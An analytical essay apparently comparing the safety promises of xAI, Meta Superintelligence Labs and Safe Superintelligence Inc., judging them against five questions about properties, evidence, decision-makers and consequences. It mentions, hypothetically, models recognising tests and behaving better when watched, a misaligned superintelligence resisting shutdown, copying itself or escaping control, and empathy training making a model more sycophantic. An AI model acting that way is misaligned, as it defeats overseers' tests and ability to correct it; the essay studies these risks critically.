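# Safe-superintelligence claims of xAI, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Safe Superintelligence Inc.

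## The three companies and what a claim of safe superintelligence must specify

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Three of the American companies trying to build it have each promised, on different grounds, that it will be safe or good for people. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the AI division of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is a research start-up led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Musk expects safety to come from an AI's curiosity and love of truth, Meta from giving everyone a personal superintelligent assistant, and SSI from research that keeps safety ahead of capability. None of them has published a technical plan for getting a superintelligence to do what people intend.

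### The companies

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, five years after he left OpenAI, which he had co-founded. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reported that he wanted an AI that could "understand the universe", and that he argued human-level AI was coming whatever he did, so he could only watch or take part. He also did not want a single company to dominate the field.

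The company's main product is Grok, a chatbot and the family of models behind it. Musk folded xAI into SpaceX months before October 2026 (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The AI unit, renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 in August (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*) and Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). On 4 October, Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the unit would change its name again, to SpaceXSI, but gave no date.

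Meta turned to superintelligence after its Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, for advice, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reports that Zuckerberg remembers its two main principles as hiring a small number of exceptional people and being willing to start again from scratch. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

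The lab's models are called Muse. On 8 September 2026, Meta released a personal agent, also called Muse, in the United States. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. People downloaded Muse more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable so far and as "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". In November, Meta released a small, cheap model for repetitive work (Meta, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026).

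Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. Their opening statement called safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map" (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). Gross left a year later, and Sutskever is now chief executive and Levy is president, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and just over 50 staff, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026); it had raised $7 billion by August 2026 without putting a product on sale.

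### What the two words mean

Writers on AI usually separate superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would roughly match a human in all areas. The words "nearly all" in the definition of superintelligence matter because AI already beats the best humans in some areas. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, but mathematics is only one field. In a post, Wang took the proof as a sign that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He thought the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer intelligence.

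The word "superintelligence" is also now used more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would now say "super" where they had said "artificial", and Musk's renaming of his AI unit followed, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Under that usage any chatbot counts as a superintelligence, so the "SI" in SpaceXSI is no evidence of what Grok can do. A promise about "superintelligence" could, on a generous reading, cover products already on sale. The promises are worth examining only if the word has its narrower meaning.

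Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity intend. Those intentions can conflict, so a system perfectly aligned with its owner might still be a disaster for everybody else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a February 2023 post quoted by Hagy that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology.

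Intelligence alone does not solve the problem. A very intelligent machine would probably understand what people meant, but it could use that understanding to pursue a different goal. Suppose a customer asks an appliance salesman on commission for a cheap fridge that will last. He understands what she wants, perhaps better than she could have put it herself, but his pay depends on something else, so he uses that understanding to sell her a more expensive fridge and a five-year warranty. A cleverer salesman would be better at this, and the customer would be worse off.

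Something similar can happen when developers train an AI model. They repeatedly adjust it towards outputs that score well on some measure, such as a human rater's approval or a program that passes its tests. The score stands in for what people want. A model can learn a lot about what people want and use all of that knowledge to get a high score. When the same behaviour both scores well and gives people what they want, as it mostly does in training, developers cannot tell from that behaviour which goal the model has come to pursue. The difference appears later, in situations that nobody scored. In July 2023 Sutskever and his OpenAI colleague Jan Leike wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent A.I." Sutskever founded SSI a year later to work on what its founders called the most important technical problem of our time.

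### Five questions

A promise that a superintelligence will be safe is hard to break if nobody has said what would count as breaking it. To be usable, a safety claim has to answer five questions:

1. What property must the system have?
2. How much of that property is enough?
3. What evidence would show that the system has it?
4. Who decides whether the evidence is good enough?
5. What happens if the evidence is bad?

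The answers together make a success criterion, a stated condition that, if met, would show that the company had kept its promise.

Aircraft certification has answers to all five. "Safe" on its own would be of no use to an engineer, so the rules for airliners split it into measurable properties and attach a number to each. The wing must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load that the designers expect in service. Everyone must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half of the exits blocked. The expected rate of catastrophic system failures must be below one per billion flight hours.

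The manufacturer gets evidence for the wing by bending one, which is simple but expensive. Evidence for the billion hours is much harder to get, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to log them. Engineers therefore calculate the failure rate. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours, and an independent backup fails just as often, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This is a respectable argument, but it depends entirely on the failures being independent and on the engineers' other assumptions about how the parts and the pilots behave.

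A public regulator makes the decision. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration, though it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Bad evidence can force a manufacturer to change its design, as when Airbus had to strengthen the A380's wing after a test wing broke just short of the required load in 2006.

The system can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing let an automatic flight control act on the reading of a single sensor and assumed that pilots would quickly counter any error. Two crashes killed 346 people. The evidence had been poor, and the people judging it had been too close to the company. The last question still had a working answer, since regulators around the world grounded the fleet in March 2019, and American airlines could not fly passengers on the aircraft again until the end of 2020.

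I think the questions carry over to superintelligence, but I say so with some hesitation because aircraft and AI models fail in different ways.

 The questions still apply, but the answers are harder to come by.

If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests therefore support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 3,300 tasks. If each of the 2.5 million downloads of Meta's Muse app led to one task a day, a rate just under that limit would still allow about 750 failures a day. That hardly matters if the failures are wrongly booked restaurants, but it is far too many if they are actions that nobody can reverse. A company that promises safety without giving a failure rate has not said which of these uses its system would be safe enough for. Musk said in 2023 that the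 safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", but he did not say how curious or truth-seeking an AI must be to count as safe.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is in the room, but the salesman may sell the cheap fridge if he recognises the inspector whom head office has sent in disguise, and the report on him then comes back clean. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can make a good result close to worthless as evidence, and more capable models are likely to be better at recognising tests.

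Grounding may not work for a superintelligence either. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because an aircraft does not resist. A misaligned superintelligence might resist being shut down, or might have copied itself elsewhere before anyone saw evidence of a problem. A company would then need to decide how to respond to a bad result before it builds the system, and perhaps before it trains the model.

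A defender of the three companies could fairly object that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so exact thresholds and tests depend on research that is still going on, whereas Boeing and Airbus can learn from a century of crashes. This is a reasonable objection to the questions about property, amount and evidence, but a much weaker one to the other two. A company needs no scientific breakthrough to say who can halt a training run, whether that person answers to anyone outside the company, and what result would oblige them to halt it.

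### Promises and computing power

The companies' vague promises matter because the companies have the means to act on them. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI infrastructure, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States on developing superintelligence. SSI said in July 2026 that an investment from the chip maker Nvidia would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). SpaceX has US approval to put up to a million AI data-centre satellites into orbit by 2040, according to MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026).

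These figures overstate the effort that goes into superintelligence itself. Approval for a million satellites does not mean that they will all be built. Lange (2026) reported in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* that SpaceX rents computing power to Google and Anthropic, which compete with Grok. Zuckerberg has called for most computing power to go towards serving customers rather than towards AI that improves itself. But a company that owns the machines can change what it runs on them much faster than it could build them.

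Spending on this scale also affects who decides. Wang has said that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took him aside several times in late 2025 to stress that "this model has to work", because failure would be very bad for the company's finances. Her concern was reasonable, but such pressure makes a disappointing safety test harder to accept. Wang himself wrote in November 2026 that humanity could hardly keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI without limits. He added that this path was not inevitable, and pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a Muse model for months. The delay is evidence that Meta can wait, but it does not commit the company to waiting next time, when the model may be more dangerous and the spending higher.

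## Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s pledge to keep safety ahead of capability

Nearly everything SSI has promised about safety is in a short statement its founders published online in June 2024. They said they would make their AI more capable "as fast as possible", but only while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". This would let the company "scale in peace". SSI has not publicly explained how anyone, including its own staff, would tell whether safety was ahead.

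### What the founders promised

The founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They called SSI a "straight-shot" lab, meaning that superintelligence would be its first product, with no commercial releases before it. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else up until then", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The promise to release nothing else first is the easiest part to check, and SSI has kept it so far.

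Sutskever also said he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", internet companies' name for content moderation. He had similarly likened controlling a superintelligence to keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down a year earlier, while at OpenAI. The commentary *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* notes that he said little else at the time about how humans would steer such a system.

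The comparison limits the promise to rare and very large disasters. GZERO Media objected that a system could avoid those and still perpetuate racial bias, make up answers or deceive its users. Bias and made-up answers seem to be a separate problem, and a company can reasonably define "safe" to exclude them. Deception is harder to exclude, because a system that deceives its examiners could hide a catastrophic flaw.

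Nuclear engineers also quantify safety. American regulators use a benchmark of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. SSI has compared its idea of safety to nuclear safety but has given no figure of its own.

The founders also wrote that they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems that need scientific breakthroughs. On its own, this could mean only that the same people work on both. Sutskever gave a more interesting reason in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He argued that today's models generalise far worse than people do, meaning they are bad at applying what they have learned to new situations (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*). He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours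 and wins contests, but goes on to a worse career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100.

He suspects that alignment is difficult for the same reason. A model's grasp of human values is fragile, and so is its ability to act on them. He asked whether both were "instances of unreliable generalization". If so, one discovery could make AI both more capable and easier to align, and it would make sense to work on capability and alignment together. He added that nobody could yet say what would happen if generalisation were much better.

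This argument has a gap, because better generalisation would help a model apply what it had learned in unfamiliar situations, but it might have learned the wrong thing. The fridge salesman who works for his commission can move to a different shop and sell televisions just as well, with the same motive. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a model's abilities carry over to a new setting but the goal its developers intended does not. Better generalisation may also help the intended goal carry over, provided that training pointed to the right one. But the gain in capability would come at once, and SSI would still have to show that the model's values had carried over.

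### What "ahead" requires

To keep the pledge, SSI must ensure that its most powerful system is always less capable than the highest level at which somebody has shown such systems to be safe. If its systems turned out to be harmless without such a demonstration, SSI would still have broken the pledge, because it would have relied on luck and the founders promised to be "making sure".

A model can be brilliant at mathematics and poor at running a business, so a single number can't fully describe its capability. Strictly, S would have to be above C for every ability that could do serious damage. A single number is still enough to show what the company would have to give up to keep its promise.

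Under the pledge, "as fast as possible" can only mean as fast as safety allows. If SSI's safety research got stuck for a year, capability would have to stop just below the level of safety for that year, which would be expensive with $5 billion of new hardware waiting. Such a pause is also the clearest sign of compliance that an outsider could look for, because a lab that has never slowed down for safety has either been lucky in its research or has not kept to the pledge. SSI has published nothing that would show which.

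Capability rises during a training run. If safety has to stay ahead of capability throughout, SSI must show before the run starts that the finished system will be safe.

The pledge can also be read more loosely, as requiring only that safety be ahead by the time of release. Many developers could agree to that. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree to limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Read loosely, SSI's pledge is hardly stricter than what OpenAI, its largest competitor, wants for all labs.

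The looser reading also fits poorly with a straight shot. A lab that releases nothing until it has a superintelligence will first run it on its own computers, perhaps for months, while staff use it to write code and design its successor. A misaligned system could try to escape human control during that time.

Physicists have managed the strict version at least once. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew and predicted from the trend that the chain reaction would sustain itself at about the 57th layer. They had control rods ready before they laid it. Fermi could do this because he had a theory of chain reactions and could measure how close the pile was to sustaining one, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for alignment.

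SSI could try to extrapolate from smaller models anyway. Suppose it trained models with 1%, 3% and 10% of the computation planned for a large run, and found that they worked against their instructions in 4%, 2% and 1% of the tests that gave them a chance to. The rate halves each time the computation roughly triples, so the full-sized model should misbehave in about 0.25% of tests. The decline could mean that the larger models have better goals, but the same figures would appear if their goals were not improving and they were only better at recognising a test. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when the model meets a situation that matters and that it does not take for a test.

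Testing the finished system would be more direct, but on the strict reading it comes too late. RESI, a nonprofit institute whose founders include cryptographers, also points out that tests are crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important kinds of failure are absent. Its researchers want to define safety properties in advance and build systems whose guarantees people can analyse before using them, as cryptographers do with codes. Such a guarantee would give SSI the value of S it needs for a system that does not exist yet, but no one yet has anything like it for a large neural network.

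Sutskever has openly acknowledged part of this difficulty. He told Patel that the discussion was about "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". A lab that does not know how to build a superintelligence has not let its capability get ahead of its safety, but the pledge will not constrain the lab until it learns how to build one.

In Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (September 2024), Sutskever described SSI's research as a new mountain to climb and expected the most important safety work to come once the company had climbed it. If the summit is a finished superintelligence, this is the opposite of the pledge, because it puts capability ahead of safety. A kinder interpretation is that the summit is the discovery of a new way of training AI that works at small scale. SSI would then have to do the decisive safety work between discovering the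 method and scaling it up.

### The tenfold increase in computing power

On the kinder interpretation, that time may be now. When SSI and Nvidia announced their partnership on 27 July 2026, Sutskever said that "we have research that is worthy of scaling up". The announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two years of quiet work on a new research direction and presents the tenfold increase in computing power as SSI's next stage of growth.

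How much a tenfold increase in computation would add to C is uncertain. With familiar methods, capability tends to rise with the logarithm of computation. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, so a tenfold increase is a little over half of that jump on a logarithmic scale. SSI may also divide the new machines among many experiments, in which case no single model would be ten times the size. But SSI says it is not using familiar methods. Sutskever told Patel that even a hundredfold increase would not transform everything if companies kept their current approach. He presumably expects more from his own approach, since otherwise it would not be worth scaling up.

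To apply the pledge, SSI would need to forecast the capability of the largest model it plans to train on the new hardware, have evidence that its alignment methods work at that level, and decide in advance which result would make it stop. It may have done all of this in private. When the two companies announced the hardware, they attached no safety condition to it and described the AI that SSI is working towards only as "powerful and robustly aligned".

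### Safety scores that rise by themselves

SSI might also measure S badly without noticing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far popular safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure anything apart from general ability. They collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 benchmarks of ordinary capability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

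They then computed the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most across the models, called the first principal component. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the set of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. For the 26 models trained for chat, the capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 scores, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

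Finally, they ranked the same models by each safety benchmark and checked how closely that ranking matched the capability ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, it was 62.1%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was at least as good a test of general ability as many tests designed to measure it. The correlations with training compute were nearly the same, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

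The danger is what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, which is presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. SSI could, for example, train a model with ten times the computation, see its safety score go from 70 to 80, and record that S had gone up, even though any model of that size would have scored about 80. With such a measure, S rises whenever C does, so safety can never appear to fall behind, whatever the model is actually like.

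Some dangers do shrink as models improve, because more capable systems make fewer careless mistakes. That improvement is real even if it correlates with capability, but it should not be credited to safety research. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the alignment tests with high correlations measured whether people liked the answers. SSI is unlikely to accept that as proof that a superintelligence is safe.

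The study matters more for dangers that do not shrink as models become more capable. A more capable model is less likely to cause an accident but can do more harm if someone misuses it deliberately, and an average of the two risks would not show that one is getting worse. Ren and colleagues found that people were poor at guessing which safety tests were independent of capability, so they recommend that anyone who publishes a new test report its correlation with capability. SSI could do this for its own safety measures without revealing how it trains its models, but it has not said what those measures are.

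### For and against the straight shot

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He then gave the case on both sides.

In its favour, he argues that a company with products has to join what he calls the rat race, which forces it into difficult trade-offs. Meta's finance chief told Wang privately that the next model had to work. A company with no customers doesn't need such warnings, and it can postpone a model for another six months of safety research without losing revenue.

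He also thinks that staying out of the market makes a small lab stronger than its budget suggests. The big companies spend much of their computing power on serving users, and many of their engineers work on product features. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total by then. Sutskever answered that such companies split the money among many lines of work, and that SSI had enough to prove its ideas.

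Sutskever's argument against the straight shot was that people cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is interesting, but that seeing an AI do it is "incomparable". He expects governments and the public to take AI seriously only once powerful systems are in use, and AI companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety when their own systems start to feel powerful. A lab that shows its systems to nobody does not help bring about these changes. Altman and Brockman's call for limits a year later fits his prediction about companies quite well.

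Patel thought there was a bigger problem. He could not think of another engineering field where people had made the final product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Flying became safer because aircraft crashed and engineers corrected the faults. Bugs in Linux are much harder to find than they were decades ago because so many people have used it and reported problems. He saw no reason for superintelligence to be different.

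Learning from failure works only if people survive the failure, notice it and can still change the design. A plane crash is a catastrophe for the passengers, but the aviation industry can keep working afterward. The first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it.

This reply supports SSI less than it seems to, because it argues against learning from a superintelligence's failures, while Patel was recommending gradual access, which starts with weaker systems whose failures people can survive. Even Sutskever's nuclear comparison partly supports Patel. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry overhauled its control rooms and operator training, changes that thinking alone had not brought about.

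Releasing weaker systems gives a developer evidence about S. Millions of users will find failures that 50 researchers would never think of, and each one that the developer fixes makes its estimate of S a little more trustworthy. The drawback is the rat race, which pushes C up faster. A straight shot avoids the race but goes without the evidence. Which is better depends on how much the behaviour of weak systems can reveal about strong ones. If a superintelligence fails in ways that no weaker system does, the evidence is of little use and SSI has the better argument. Patel has the better argument if most of its failures appear earlier, in smaller forms, in weaker systems. Nobody knows which is the case, though the record of other technologies favours Patel, and it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the lab that wants to do without the evidence.

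Sutskever conceded that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and said that the only question was what came "out of the door" first. He pictures something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a very quick and eager student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job.

This makes the first release less abrupt, but it makes the pledge harder to keep. A system that learns on the job keeps gaining capability after SSI has tested and released it. Patel pointed out that copies of such a system could learn thousands of different jobs at once and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do, so the whole might become superintelligent without anybody designing a better version. Before releasing the first copy, SSI would need to show that the system would stay safe through everything it might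 later learn, so testing only the initial system would not be enough.

He also said that he had changed his mind over the previous year and now put more weight on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He said this might alter SSI's plans, and that they might also change for a practical reason. He expected an AI that learns as well as a person to take between five and 20 years, which could be too long to wait for a first product. Eight months later, the company's official description had not changed, and the Nvidia announcement called SSI "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab".

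### The money, and what SSI has released

The founders wrote that SSI's business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". For now, the company runs on investors' money. When Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research and that "the answer to that question will reveal itself".

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. By spring 2025 it had raised another $2 billion, including $500 million from the investment firm Greenoaks, at a valuation of $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026. Neither company has disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg, the Financial Times and other outlets put it at $5 billion, as 智东西 notes.

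Published totals for the company's funding differ. The data firm PitchBook counted $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, and Globes gave the same figure a month after it. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) adds up the three known rounds and gets $8 billion. This is probably the best figure, because readers can see how it was calculated.

This arrangement protects SSI from pressure from customers but not from its investors, who will eventually want their money back. Globes reported in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Globes also expected SSI to return Nvidia's money by buying Nvidia's chips. If so, Nvidia, one of SSI's largest backers, profits when SSI trains bigger models and would lose money if SSI paused for a long time for safety.

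Two episodes suggest that SSI has so far stayed insulated from commercial pressure. In 2025, Meta offered to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and Sutskever refused. Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever told Patel that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to the offer and gained a lot of ready cash from the move, and that nobody else from SSI had gone with him.

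The other episode was a rumour about SSI's first language model. In late August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company would launch the model within days, but it had not done so by the end of the month. Globes reported speculation that the model could update its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while reading a document. Today's models forget what they read when a conversation ends, so this would have been a large step towards the learner that Sutskever had described. The same article said it was not at all certain that SSI had built a safer model.

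As of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or demonstration in its 29 months of existence, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). The latest post on its updates page was about Nvidia. In August, FutureSearch put the chance of a release or announcement before the end of 2026 at 38%, but by November it had lowered this to 5%. It considers continued silence through the end of 2028 the most likely single outcome, at 42%.

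It expects something from SSI partly because Sutskever has become less committed to the "straight shot", the plan to build superintelligence before releasing any product. But its timeline puts the Patel interview, in which he described this change of mind, in July 2026, next to the Nvidia deal. He gave the interview in 2025. He has therefore had a year to act on the change, and SSI has still shown the public nothing.

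### Secrecy

SSI discloses as little about its research as about its products. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, wrote that even investors had seen little of the research. When Patel asked how AI might learn as reliably as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions on the question, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one of those that are not. Asked later what SSI would do differently to make superintelligence go well, he said the company had a different technical approach.

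Nobody outside SSI can check the pledge. The company decides what counts as safe, measures it and judges the result, and it has released no model for outside assessors to test. Even an honest team can fool itself this way, especially if it has spent years on an idea and wants it to be right. Sutskever told Patel that a researcher needs a "top-down belief" to keep going when experiments contradict him, because the experiment may only have a bug. That is probably good advice for making discoveries, but it is a worrying habit in someone who has to decide whether a bad safety result is real.

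Secrecy also limits the good that SSI can do. Sutskever expects several companies to build very powerful AI at roughly the same time. If SSI finds a way to align such systems and keeps it secret, the others will build theirs without it, and the public will be little safer.

The commercial defence of SSI's secrecy is that the company is small and has much less money than its competitors, so its ideas are nearly all it has. The safety defence rests on the claim that safety and capability come in tandem. If better generalisation is the key to both, SSI cannot publish what makes AI safer without also publishing what makes it more powerful. Every other lab would then become more capable, whether or not it took the same care. Sutskever believes that even releasing a product would give something away. Competitors would not learn how the method worked, but they would learn that "something different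 is possible, and that is information", and they would start looking for it.

This is a fair reason to keep the training method secret, but it doesn't justify withholding who can halt a training run and when they would have to, because competitors couldn't build anything from that information. SSI could also let outsiders examine its evidence in confidence. Nvidia invested only after getting what it called "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research", so SSI can evidently show its work to a visitor without losing its secrets. It could offer the same access to a safety reviewer with no commercial interest in the company.

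## Sutskever's proposal to build AI that cares about sentient life

Sutskever has said more about what goals a superintelligence should have than about how SSI would build one. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he complained that the whole industry had fixed on one idea, self-improving AI, and said it would be better to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient beings are those that can feel, so the phrase covers people, probably most animals and possibly some machines. He meant this as advice to every AI company, and later in the interview he listed it among SSI's aims.

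### The argument

Sutskever made his case in a few sentences. With the missing steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. A superintelligent AI will itself be sentient.
2. It will need to predict what other beings do, and the most efficient way is to reuse the circuits with which it models itself.
3. A mind that models others with its own circuits comes to share some of what they feel. This happens in people, who have some empathy even for animals.
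4. The AI's empathy will follow what it has in common with others. It will share sentience with people and animals, but it will not belong to the human species.
5. It will therefore be easier to build an AI that cares about sentient life than one that cares about human life alone.

In support he mentioned mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do it. He did not state the point about common ground, though without it the argument gives no reason to prefer sentient life to humanity as a target. He said only that "there's a case to be made", and he granted that human empathy for animals might not be big enough. Even if caring about sentient life is easier to instil than caring about humanity, it could still be beyond anyone's ability.

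*We Are Nowhere Near AGI. That's Bad for Animal Rights*, a sympathetic essay on an animal-rights blog, reads the passage as a scientific prediction that AI will come to care about sentient beings as it becomes intelligent. It argues that social understanding is the hardest part of intelligence and may require empathy. As evidence of the difficulty, it notes that people can hit a precise target on the Moon several days from now but cannot predict the stock market five minutes ahead. If the essay were right, every gain in intelligence would make AI kinder, and alignment would need little separate work. Sutskever did not go that far. He told Patel that getting the first systems to care "needs to be achieved", which suggests that he does not consider it inevitable. Another sympathetic reader, the LessWrong writer soycarts, quoted the passage on the day of the interview as a match for a view soycarts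 had defended since August 2025.

### From parental love to sentient life

In 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever used a parent as his model of a kind superintelligence. He told Time that babies are a precedent for a less intelligent being that gets far more intelligent ones to act in its interests. He wanted developers to imprint something similar on AI systems, "so they feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies". The web note *to work towards a plurality of humanity-loving AGIs* takes its title from his Twitter biography at the time.

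Parental love differs importantly from care for sentient life because it favours particular individuals. A mother loves her baby more than she loves strangers' babies, and would not give it up to help two of them. An AI that loved humanity as a parent loves a child would put humanity first, but one that cared about sentient life in general might not.

Parental love also comes from natural selection, since parents who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. AI developers would need another way to instil it. "How does this imprinting work?" Sutskever asked in 2023, and he was still puzzled when he spoke to Patel. He could see how a genome might make people like the smell of food, by connecting the brain's reward system to a sensor in the nose. But people also care a great deal about their social standing, which no sensor detects and which much of the brain has to work to assess. He had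 considered whether the genome marks a fixed place in the brain and rewards activity there, but rejected the idea because children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the half that remains. So evolution has shown that a mind can reliably care about something abstract, but engineers have learned almost nothing from it about how to produce that concern.

Sutskever's example is also about wanting to be liked, not caring about people. An AI that badly wanted people's approval might flatter them. In a preliminary experiment, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with rewards for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but also slightly more likely to go along with users' mistakes and less honest about its beliefs. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training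 run on one model. But raters can tell whether an answer sounds caring much more easily than whether the model cares.

### Does modelling a mind lead to caring about it?

The claim that it is efficient to model others with one's own circuits is most plausible when the minds are alike. People can guess how a stranger will feel about losing her wallet by imagining losing their own. But imagining life as an ant is a poor way to predict what an ant will do, and entomologists do better with statistics. If a superintelligence differs from people as much as people differ from ants, its most efficient way to predict people may not involve comparing them to itself.

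Language models fit Sutskever's argument better. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so any circuits they use to describe themselves probably developed from those they use to describe people. SSI has not said whether its systems learn the same way.

Even with shared circuits, an AI may not care about others. A good con man can imagine exactly how his victim feels and use that to cheat him. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave standardised psychological tests of both to several small and large language models. The models did well on cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy, which is the same pattern as the con man's. The low scores do not settle what goes on inside the models, because psychologists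 designed such tests for humans and a model's answers may reflect how its developers taught it to talk about feelings.

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on three small models. Given a random empathic passage and a random non-empathic one, the probe at each model's best layer ranked the empathic one higher 99.6% to 100% of the time. Removing 41 giveaway words about empathy made no difference. One of the three was an "uncensored" model, trained to remove its safety guardrails, and the probe worked about as well on it as on the others. A model can apparently represent empathy clearly whether or not its developers have trained it to behave well, which suggests that it could understand kindness without acting kindly.

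Humans are also a discouraging precedent. They understand that animals suffer, and many countries have laws against cruelty, but people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. A superintelligence that cared about people as much as people care about chickens would still care somewhat about sentient life. Sutskever therefore needs to specify how much care is enough, which he has not done.

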